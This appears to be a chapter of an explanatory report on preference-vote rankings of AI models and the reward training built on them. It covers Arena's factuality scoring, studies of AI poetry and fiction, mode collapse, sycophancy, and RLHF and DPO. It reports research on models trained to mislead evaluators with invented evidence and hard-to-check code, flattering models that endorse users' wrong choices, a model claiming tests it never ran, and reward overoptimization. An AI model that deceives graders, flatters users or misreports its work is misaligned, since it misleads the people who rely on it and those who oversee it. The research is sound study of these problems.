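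Answers that sounded more assertive tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether assertiveness raised the scores or good answers sound more assertive.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

If people approve of wrong answers that sound right, a model trained to win their approval might learn to produce them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with a reward model trained on Arena votes. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training of this kind.)

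The model they trained read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. They earned $3 instead of $1.50 for a correct judgement.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments. They also ran a programming version, which rewarded the model when a program passed its two easiest tests. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The last two columns cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

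| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any version, so the higher approval did not come from more correct answers. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were consistent, and the model's invented evidence was more believable. One argument included invented statistics about the economic benefits of free academic journals, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. One of these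 passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program, which the students easily recognized as wrong, had passed 58.3%.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and disputed the result in a machine-learning conference blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software had cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, which left too little information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models never saw the passage. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer and got no credit for finding it, so it could only learn to argue persuasively. According to the critics, Wen's team defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, though they hadn't mentioned it in the paper.

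Chandna and colleagues restored the passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Training on the Arena-based reward then raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only this one of the three versions and didn't repeat the evaluation with people. When they cut the passages from the newer model's test, its accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text may not fully explain the earlier results.

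The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training on votes teaches models to mislead. It weakens the evidence about people much less, because the evaluators had the full passage. Reading 5,000 tokens takes perhaps 15 minutes, and they had three, so they had to rely largely on the argument. They accepted 70% of the wrong answers when the arguments were good. Arena sets no time limit, but it also doesn't pay voters to be right. A reward model that never sees the passage is in much the same position as a voter who can't check a claim.

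### Surge AI's audit of Arena votes

Surge AI analysed 500 real Arena votes, which none of these experiments did, and reported that it disagreed with 52% of them. Surge competes with Arena in selling human evaluation, and in its article it called Arena's data "garbage inputs".

In one of its two examples, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the rectangular pan has nearly twice the area. In the other, a voter asked about a line in *The Wizard of Oz*, and the winning answer put it in the wrong scene. The examples show that a false answer can beat a true one even when the error is easy to check, but they don't show how often this happens.

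The 52% can't show that either. Surge presents it as the share of votes that were wrong, but when two letters to a landlord are both sound, a disagreement over which is better is a matter of taste. The article doesn't explain how Surge chose the votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew which answer had won, or how often they agreed with each other. If the votes were a random sample, chance could have moved the figure by about four points either way, but choosing votes that looked suspicious could have moved it much further.

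The figure is also surprisingly high. If voters and reviewers both had to pick a winner, agreeing 48% of the time would be no better than chance. The experts in LMSYS's early check agreed with voters far more often, although those battles were between unequal models. Surge's reviewers may have been able to choose "tie" or "both are bad", in which case many of the disagreements could be about whether there was a winner.

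A better audit would draw votes at random and have reviewers check both answers for factual errors without knowing which one won. It would then keep the votes in which exactly one answer contains an error and count how often that answer won. About 400 such votes would give the rate to within five percentage points.

### How Arena scores factual accuracy

In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking for its text and search tables that combines votes with automated fact-checking. Arena said it did this because checking claims by hand is slow, so votes may not reflect accuracy.

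Arena takes a random sample of battles and splits each answer into separate claims. It keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and verifiable on the web. "The current president of the US is 82 years old" qualifies, whether or not it is true, but an opinion about the president's performance does not. Programs then search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using claims it has already established as true or false, so that, for example, about 80% of the claims given a probability of 80% should be true.

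Next, Arena averages the probabilities for each answer and turns the two averages into the result of a "factuality battle":

A's result = s((p_A − p_B) / T)

Here s is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, p_A and p_B are the averages for the two answers, and T controls how much a gap between them counts. Suppose A's claims average 95% and B's average 85%. If T were 0.05, A would get 0.88 of a win and B 0.12. Arena sets T so that these results are as spread out as the votes. Since most votes are a full win or a full loss, T is presumably small enough that even a modest gap in accuracy counts as nearly a full win.

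If only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties on factuality when they are true overall and loses when they are false overall. If neither answer makes any, Arena leaves the battle out of the factuality calculation but still counts the vote. An answer that tells the parent to ask a pharmacist would therefore tie with one that gives the right dose and beat one that gives the wrong dose.

Finally, Arena fits one set of strengths to the votes and the factuality battles together. It chooses the strengths that minimise

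(1 − w) × (error on votes) + w × (error on factuality battles)

plus a small penalty for large strengths. The errors are the same cross-entropy that Arena minimises in its ordinary ranking, and w is the weight on factuality, 25% by default.

Suppose two models have been compared only with each other. Model A wins 55% of the votes, a lead of 35 points, but averages 40% in factuality battles. If each error is averaged per battle, the fit gives A a win rate of 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 40% = 51.25%, and its lead shrinks to nine points. A would fall behind if its factuality average dropped below 35%. The leading models on the text table are less than 35 points apart in votes, so a smaller difference in accuracy could change their order.

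### Which models gained and which lost

Arena had checked more than two million claims by the launch, as the table shows:

| | Text | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Battles checked | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Claims checked | over 1.3 million | over 700,000 |
| Battles with at least one checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Claims judged true | 87% | 89% |

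At these rates, three text answers contain about two false claims on average, so a voter reading two answers would often have at least one error to find.

Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as Arena increased the weight on factuality. OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models gained or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Most openly available models also lost points, but Mistral Medium 3.5 did not.

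OpenAI was the only developer whose main models had become steadily more accurate as well as more popular. Google's most accurate models were still the older Gemini 2.5 series. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, remained the most accurate Opus model until version 4.8. Voters, however, favoured Anthropic, which had four of the top six places in the ordinary text table in August 2026, while OpenAI's best model was 18th, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*.

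Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality scores, and called the two "largely orthogonal", meaning nearly unrelated. This suggests that votes carry little information about accuracy. If voters consistently rewarded false answers, as Surge claims, we'd expect a negative correlation.

Arena didn't report how often the more accurate answer lost the vote. Readers can't calculate this from the correlation, which compares models' overall scores rather than individual battles. Arena has both a vote and a factuality result for many thousands of battles, so it could easily publish the figure, which would be more useful than anything in Surge's audit.

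### What the factuality score misses

The score depends on an automated checker, and Arena gave no error rate for it. Even a small error rate matters when most claims are true. If the checker wrongly rejected 5% of true claims and caught every false one, about a third of the claims it marked false would be true. Arena's adjustment should correct such mistakes on average, but not if they are more common for some models or subjects. Legal and government questions had the lowest accuracy of any field, which could be due to errors by either the models or the checker.

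Language models are also biased judges. Arena (2026) reported in September that they choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. Checking a single claim against web pages is less prone to this bias than choosing between whole answers, but a model checking a claim could still share a false belief with the model that wrote it if both were trained on similar text.

The factuality score doesn't count errors that can't be checked on the web. An answer may summarise the user's own contract wrongly or leave out a drug's most dangerous side effect without making a false claim that the checker would examine. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) gives another example, in which a model claims to have run tests on a program when it ran none. The checker also couldn't assess most answers to the passage questions in the experiment by Wen and colleagues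 if the passage were a private document that a user had pasted in.

Another problem is that averaging gives every claim equal weight. A wrong dose lowers the average only as much as a wrong date for the drug's approval. A short answer with one true claim also scores higher than a long one with nine true claims and one trivial error. Arena acknowledges that its checking is "very pedantic" and relies on the votes to penalize models that stay accurate by saying little. That should work against models that refuse to answer, since voters dislike refusals, but a vague, friendly answer might do well on both measures.

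Arena chose a weight of 25% because it wanted to keep inaccurate models from ranking high while still respecting people's preferences. No calculation can show that this is the right balance. A user looking up medicines would probably want a higher weight than one drafting birthday messages, but users can only switch the correction on or off. Arena has published graphs of how the scores change at other weights, so readers can see whether a model's position depends on the choice. A higher weight usually widens the margins of error, because Arena has checked far fewer battles than people have voted on.

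The factuality ranking was off by default at launch and appears to have stayed off. Neither Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) nor its leaderboard changelog through late October seems to announce a change, and in mid-October IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) still described the scores as reflecting users' subjective preferences. So the scores in the November text table are presumably based on votes alone. To see the combined ranking, a reader has to open the filters on the text or search table and choose "Factuality" under "Corrections".

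## Ranking creative writing and conversation

A ranking of birthday poems is meant to measure people's reactions, so no fact-checker can test the votes the way a pharmacist can check a choice between two answers about a dose of medicine. The result depends on who votes and how much they read before voting. Conversation and advice are also difficult to rank because their effects may only appear after the vote.

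### What general readers made of AI poems

Porter and Machery (2024) began their study, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, with 50 poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, a contemporary American. They had ChatGPT write 50 more in the same poets' styles and used the first poems it produced, so that nobody could select the best ones.

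In one experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Another 696 people rated ten of the poems, five by poets and five by ChatGPT, on 14 qualities using a scale from 1 to 7. For overall quality, the AI poems scored about one point higher on average, and every AI poem scored higher than all five by poets. The AI poems' lead was largest for rhythm, at 1.17 points, and close to zero for originality.

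Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human-written ones for incoherence. This is plausible, since about 90% of the people in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year at most. But people don't always prefer what is easiest. In *Parallelisms and deviations*, a study of poetic language, readers rated poems more aesthetically pleasing than proverbs or humorous couplets, although they found the poems hardest to understand.

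The ratings also cover only ten poems. With 696 raters, we know quite precisely how people felt about those ten, but much less about AI poems in general.

Some raters were told, truthfully or not, who had written the poems. Those who believed an AI had written them gave scores about 0.8 points lower than those who believed a poet had. That difference is nearly as large as the AI poems' lead, which is a good reason to hide the author's name until after the vote.

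In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) criticised the poems themselves. The economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024) argued that people's poor taste hardly makes the result less important. Both can be right, because Davis was judging the poems and the blog was discussing what readers like, which is all that a preference ranking measures.

### Expert and general readers of fiction

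Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared the preferences of trained writers and general readers. They asked 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions and sample passages. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online then judged pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. The writers did not judge their own excerpts.

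The researchers also trained separate copies of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI's excerpt over the person's.

| AI model | Question | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given instructions and samples | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
| Given instructions and samples | Which is better written? | 27% | 57% |
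| Trained on the author's books | Which is closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |
| Trained on the author's books | Which is better written? | 58% | 70% |

The first two rows are calculated from the paper's odds ratios. For experts judging quality, the ratio is 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing. But this ratio is the odds that the AI's excerpt wins divided by the odds that the person's excerpt wins, so it is the square of the ordinary odds. The experts preferred the person's excerpt a little less than three times as often as the AI's.

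The groups still differ widely. On Arena's scale, the experts put the untrained models' writing about 177 points below people's, while the general readers put it 52 points above. That difference of about 229 points is roughly the gap between the leader of the text table and Granite 4.1 8B.

Experts also agreed with each other far more than general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, experts scored 0.41 for quality and general readers scored 0.08. This means two experts chose the same excerpt about 77% of the time, compared with 55% for two general readers. A general reader who consults a ranking based on other general readers' votes therefore learns little about which story she would like.

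However, once GPT-4o was trained further on an author's books, the experts too preferred its writing to that of people. Software for detecting AI text caught 97% of the original AI excerpts but only 3% of those from the trained models, and the experts had tended to reject the excerpts it rated most likely to be AI-written. They objected partly to habits such as clichés, which the extra training reduced. They may also have marked some excerpts down because they recognized them as AI writing.

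The choice between expert and general readers can reverse the result when an AI is compared with a person. None of these comparisons was between two AI models, so they don't show that the two groups would rank models differently. Operators should therefore test both groups on the models they rank.

### Predicting readers' choices automatically

Expert readers are expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid theirs $75 for every ten judgements of quality. At that rate, it would cost about $10,500 to collect 1,400 votes, which is barely enough to distinguish two models 18 points apart. Some researchers have therefore tried using language models as judges.

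*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories with known reader preferences. The best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with readers 73% of the time. Models trained on another 43,827 pairs reached 78%, and an online study found that their choices also matched people's on new machine-written stories.

A program can predict readers' preferences 78% of the time, even though two readers in the fiction study agreed only 55% of the time. This is presumably because the Reddit preferences combine the reactions of many readers, which are easier to predict than one person's choice. A judge trained on these preferences learns the taste of people who read stories on Reddit. An operator could use it to rank models cheaply for that audience, but not to find out whether a literary editor would agree.

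For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Scores from reward models and language-model judges matched people's average judgements less closely when people disagreed or when the answers were about equally good. Some of that drop is arithmetic, since there is less difference to predict between answers of similar quality, but voters choosing between two good stories face this kind of comparison.

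### How much of a text one vote can judge

Two stories of 2,000 words each take about 15 minutes to read, but Arena lets people vote after reading only the first paragraph of each. If enough people do this, the ranking will reward strong openings and barely penalize weak endings.

Chakrabarty and colleagues dealt with this by keeping excerpts under 450 words and asking readers to explain each choice in two or three sentences, with evidence from the text. The short excerpts let them compare voice and style but couldn't show whether a model can keep a plot coherent for 300 pages, so the results are weak evidence about whole novels.

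An operator who wants to rank long stories could pay a randomly chosen group of voters to read two stories to the end, and ask them which they prefer after the openings and again when they finish. If voters could choose whether to finish, those who did would tend to be the ones who liked the openings. If many voters change their minds, the first vote is a poor substitute for the second.

*Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) extends Scale AI's Showdown ranking to spoken conversation and found a similar problem there. Over half of the battles come after the first exchange, and some come after the twentieth. In the early exchanges, models lose mostly because they misheard the user. From the eleventh exchange onwards, losses are more often due to what the model said. A ranking based only on opening exchanges would therefore mostly reward models for hearing the user correctly.

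Even a vote cast after twenty exchanges compares only the models' next replies. Both models continue the same conversation, so the vote can't show which would have handled the earlier exchanges better. Arena's ordinary battles come closer to judging whole conversations because each model continues from its own earlier replies, but the user has to talk to both at once and rarely has a reason to do that for an hour.

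### Why raters favour familiar writing

Readers may also prefer a text simply because it resembles what they have read before. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias. The paper draws on psychological research showing that people tend to like familiar things and to judge text that is easy to process as better and more truthful.

They measured how typical a text is by asking how probable it is according to a base model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no post-training. They then assumed that a rater's score works like this:

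score = true quality + α × log(probability of the text) + noise

If α is zero, a text's typicality doesn't affect raters' scores. If α is positive, raters score the more typical of two equally good texts higher.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more typical answer in a pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each give or take 0.07.

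This is good evidence that raters preferred the more typical answers, but weaker evidence that typicality was the reason. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also use more predictable language. The bias could also differ in size for poems and jokes, because HelpSteer covers general requests.

### From a small preference to the same joke every time

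A slight preference for the familiar can have a large effect on a model trained to please raters. Such training usually rewards the model for high scores and penalises it for moving away from the base model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best the model can do is to produce each answer with a probability proportional to

(original probability)^γ × e^(true quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose the base model produces four equally funny jokes about coffee 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. With no typicality bias, γ is 1 and the proportions stay the same. Typicality bias breaks ties in favor of the more common jokes, which raises γ. If γ is 2, the proportions become 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. If γ is 4, the most common joke appears 72% of the time and the rarest almost disappears.

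Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse. The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 can't be used to predict how severe it should be, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer.

Mode collapse could also happen without a bias towards the familiar. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) attributes it to the penalty, which the paper says makes models give too much weight to majority opinion. Suppose 60% of people prefer joke A to joke B, and the base model tells both equally often. If the penalty's strength, β, is 1, the trained model will tell A 60% of the time, matching the split. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the 1.5-to-1 odds to the tenth power, so the model tells A about 58 times as often as B. Both mechanisms may operate at once, so removing typicality bias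 from the votes wouldn't necessarily restore variety.

Training on preferences doesn't always reduce variety. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counted only differences that matter for the task, such as a different plot rather than different wording. By that measure, variety didn't collapse when the researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on preferences, and it sometimes rose. However, this was one small model, and Meta had already post-trained it, so it may have lost much of its variety beforehand. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained on example answers can end up less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

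### Different models, similar answers

Jiang and colleagues found that different models often give similar answers, so a user who is tired of one model's jokes may not get much variety by switching to another. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. A program converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers compared the lists. Unrelated answers had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Answers by the same model to the same request averaged over 0.8 in 79% of cases, and answers by different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

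When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most answers compared it to a river. Two models wrote an identical motto for a social media page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Both models came from Alibaba, so the match is less striking than one between models from rival companies.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. A metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief contain different ideas but share a subject, length and tone. Pairs of answers with different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Some sameness therefore remains, but much less than a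 comparison with unrelated answers suggests. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes that comparison as only a reference for the scale.

The original paper also described the time metaphors as two groups, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. The two-group description was wrong, but the answers were at least as concentrated as it implied.

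No one knows whether people's answers to this request would be more varied, since the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time and people might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by collecting answers from people online, but suspected that AI had written most of them and gave up on the comparison. Some evidence comes from other tasks. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) compared models with people in two areas where researchers already had detailed human data. No model was as varied as people, and models trained on preferences were generally less varied than those trained only to follow instructions.

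Votes on single pairs of responses don't measure how much a model repeats itself. Suppose model A answers every request for a coffee joke with the same excellent joke, while model B has 50 different ones that are just as good. Most voters ask for a coffee joke only once, so each model wins half the time and their scores are equal. But a café that wants a new joke on its noticeboard every morning should choose B. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

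### Agreement and flattery

In conversation, people often judge what a model says about them. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake to one that corrected it.

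*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) examines advice about personal problems. It reports that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI.

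Participants who got sycophantic responses became less willing to repair the conflict and more convinced that they were right. Yet they rated these responses higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. If they had been voting in battles, their votes would probably have moved the sycophantic model up the ranking.

The experiments measured what people intended to do, not how the conflicts turned out. Some participants may have been right, so agreeing with them may have been good advice. But the AI models endorsed people much more than other people do, which would be justified only if human advisers are far too critical.

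### Effects that appear after the vote

Suppose a woman has argued with her brother about selling their late father's house. One model tells her that he is being selfish, and another asks how the sale might look to him. She votes for the first within a minute. She learns whether the advice helped only later, perhaps after months, when her vote has long been part of the ranking. Her brother doesn't get to vote, though he may suffer much of any harm the advice causes.

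Asking her again a month later would help only if she had come to regret the advice. Sycophantic advice can make people more certain they were right, so she might still approve of it even if she and her brother were no longer speaking. An operator would need to ask about outcomes as well as satisfaction, such as whether the siblings had settled their dispute.

In ordinary battles, researchers also cannot trace a later effect to one model, because the voter has read both answers. To measure it, they would have to assign people at random to one model for several weeks and compare the groups afterwards. Such a study would be slow and expensive, and new models might replace the ones being tested before the results arrived. It would be most worthwhile for models that many people use for personal advice.

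Tracking what users do can reveal things that a single vote misses, but it can also mislead. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return to the sycophantic model, so frequent return visits don't necessarily mean that a model gives good advice. Arena had a different problem with its table for agents, which scores models partly on how they respond to correction. Until September 2026, it counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. Arena now assesses every reply it can judge.

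### Is enjoyment enough?

Enjoyment is a good goal for much creative work. If someone asks for a funny poem for a colleague's retirement and everyone at the party laughs, it hardly matters that a literary critic would dislike it. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that their general readers resemble book buyers more closely than the experts do. They also cite a blind New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones. The experts' training alone is not a good enough reason for an operator to overrule such readers.

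That defence works best when the voter is the intended reader, has read the whole text and wants only to enjoy it. A novelist asking for criticism of her draft wants to improve the book, but she may enjoy praise more than the advice she needs. Enjoyment is an even poorer measure of advice for someone deciding whether to leave a marriage. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering, even though many people enjoy flattery.

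Even where enjoyment is the goal, people who enjoy difficult poetry are a minority on an open website, so their votes will barely affect the ranking. Publishing separate rankings for different kinds of reader would serve them without implying that everyone else has the wrong taste.

### Expert panels, separate votes and measures of variety

Ying and colleagues built WritingPreferenceBench, a set of paired texts scored by professional evaluators. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reused 263 of the pairs, reports that the 11 evaluators spent eight hours learning a shared marking scheme, then scored each text from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The two texts in a pair have similar lengths and no grammatical or factual errors, so neither length nor such errors can decide the result.

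The training probably makes the evaluators more consistent, but partly by teaching them the same taste. If the marking scheme gives humour too little weight, all 11 may do the same. A panel is most useful when its members resemble the people whose approval matters, such as the editors who would commission the work.

Separate questions can also show why a model lost. In *Voice Showdown*, users who compare spoken replies can say that the losing model misheard them, gave a poor answer or sounded worse. Misunderstanding the user was a factor in 51% of losses for OpenAI's GPT Realtime 1.5, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 Omni lost almost entirely because of how it sounded. These reasons don't affect the scores. For stories, an operator could ask which one was more enjoyable and which was more original, and publish a ranking for each. Voters would need to judge the two qualities separately, though, and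 someone who loved a story may call it original without thinking much about whether it is.

Variety needs a separate test because it belongs to a set of answers. An operator could ask each model for 50 answers to the same request, have someone label the main idea in each, and calculate the effective number of ideas:

e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers with idea i. Five equally common ideas give 5, and one idea repeated 50 times gives 1. If one idea takes 80% of the answers and four others take 5% each, the result is about 2.2, because the rare ideas get little weight.

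The result depends heavily on how the operator counts. Schaeffer and colleagues found an effective number of 6.2 for metaphors about time, but some models had listed several metaphors in one answer. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, the figure was 1.9. An operator should also report quality alongside variety, since a model could get a perfect variety score by writing 50 different bad poems.

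Users can get more variety just by changing the request. *Verbalized Sampling* recommends asking for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time, and people's ratings rose by about 26%. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. The most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

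Developers can also reward variety during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training data, describes methods that favour good but unusual answers or directly reward novelty and surprise. A model trained this way may do no better in a preference ranking, because each voter sees only one of its answers and may well prefer a more familiar answer from another model.

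## Predicting votes with a model and training on the predictions

Developers train chatbots with reward models, which learn from past votes to predict how people would judge a new answer. The people who run rankings have begun to use such predictions to place new models before anyone has voted on them.

### How a reward model learns from votes

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. The developer replaces the part that predicts the next word with a part that returns one number, the answer's score. Votes compare two answers while the reward model reads one at a time, so training needs a rule that connects the two. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula:

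P(winner beats loser) = s(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w and r_l are the scores of the answers that won and lost the vote, and s is the logistic function. For each vote, training tries to lower the loss:

loss = −ln s(r_w − r_l)

If the winning answer scores 1.5 and the losing one 1.0, the gap is 0.5, the predicted chance of the actual result is 62%, and the loss is 0.47. A gap of 2 gives a chance of 88% and a loss of 0.13. If the reward model had scored the losing answer 2 points higher than the winner, the chance would be 12% and the loss 2.13. Training on a vote pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, and the size of each push is one minus the predicted chance of the actual result. The pushes in these three cases are 0.38, 0.12 and 0.88, so the reward model learns most from the votes it predicted badly.

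This is the same formula used to rank models, applied to individual answers. A ranking gives each model one number, calculated without using the text of its answers. A reward model calculates a number for each answer from its text, so it can score answers that nobody has voted on, including those from models that didn't exist when people voted. The score's reliability depends on how closely the answer resembles those in the votes.

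Voters disagree, so the loss never gets close to zero. If 60% of voters prefer answer A to answer B, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. The average loss is then 0.67, hardly better than the 0.69 from guessing. A small gap between scores may mean that the answers are equally good or that voters are split. Scores for different prompts aren't strictly comparable, because the votes only provide information about gaps between answers to the same prompt. Adding ten to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave those gaps unchanged.

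### Training a chatbot on the scores

The developer has the chatbot write several answers to the same prompt, and the reward model scores them. Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, for an average of 3. Training makes the above-average answer more probable and the two below-average answers less probable, and leaves the third roughly as it was.

Developers usually don't let the chatbot chase the score without limit. They have it maximise

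average score − β × drift

where drift is the average of ln(new probability / original probability) over the answers the chatbot now writes, and β is the strength of the penalty that can also narrow a model's range of jokes.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. The best chatbot under the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. Turning that round gives the score in terms of the probabilities:

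r = β × ln(new probability / original probability) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is the same for both answers in a battle, so it cancels out when one reward is subtracted from the other. The developer can put the resulting expression for the difference into the reward model's loss and train the chatbot directly on the votes.

Say β is 0.1, and training has made the winning answer ten times as probable as it was and the losing answer a tenth as probable. The gap is 0.1 × (2.30 + 2.30) = 0.46, which gives a predicted win chance of 61%. Because this prediction is calculated from the chatbot's own probabilities, the chatbot is in effect its own reward model.

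This method, DPO for short, is simpler and takes less computing power, and many developers of open models have used it. But in its basic form it never grades new answers that the chatbot writes. The loss also depends only on how the winning answer's probability changes relative to the losing answer's, so it can fall even as the chatbot becomes less likely to write the answer people chose. For example, if the winning answer becomes half as probable and the losing one a twentieth as probable, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58. The lost probability goes to other answers, which people may never have compared.

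### When the predicted score rises and quality falls

A reward model's scores contain errors, and training favors answers whose scores those errors inflate. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Answers that score four points above average are then, on average, only two points above average in true quality, and error accounts for the other two.

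Choosing high-scoring answers still improves quality in that example, but by less than it appears to. Quality starts to fall when the chatbot moves away from the kinds of answers that people voted on. For example, a reward model may have learned from votes that 400-word answers usually beat 200-word ones. It may then give a 4,000-word answer an even higher score, although nobody voted on one that long. Training can exaggerate the bias towards typical text in the same way.

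Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They couldn't ask people to judge every stage of training, so they used a large reward model's scores as the "true" quality. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the large one, then either selected answers that scored highly on the smaller models or trained a model to produce them. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

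In the simplest version, the researchers generated n answers and kept the one with the highest predicted score. The gain in true quality followed the curve

gain = d × (p − q × d)

where d is the square root of the drift, and p and q depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = p/2q and is gone at p/q, so going twice as far as the best stopping point wipes out the whole improvement. For training by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot itself, the curve had a slightly different shape but also rose and fell. Larger reward models and more votes put off the decline. The drift penalty helped no more than stopping early would have.

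The experiment is old and used a model in place of people, so developers today can't use its curves to decide when to stop training. But it shows why they can't judge a chatbot by the score it was trained to raise. They need fresh judgements from people, or at least from a source that played no part in the training.

### How much of the gain is length

Voters tend to prefer longer answers, so a reward model learns to score them higher. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement from training came from length alone. They used three public sets of preference data and compared the scores of answers of similar length before and after training.

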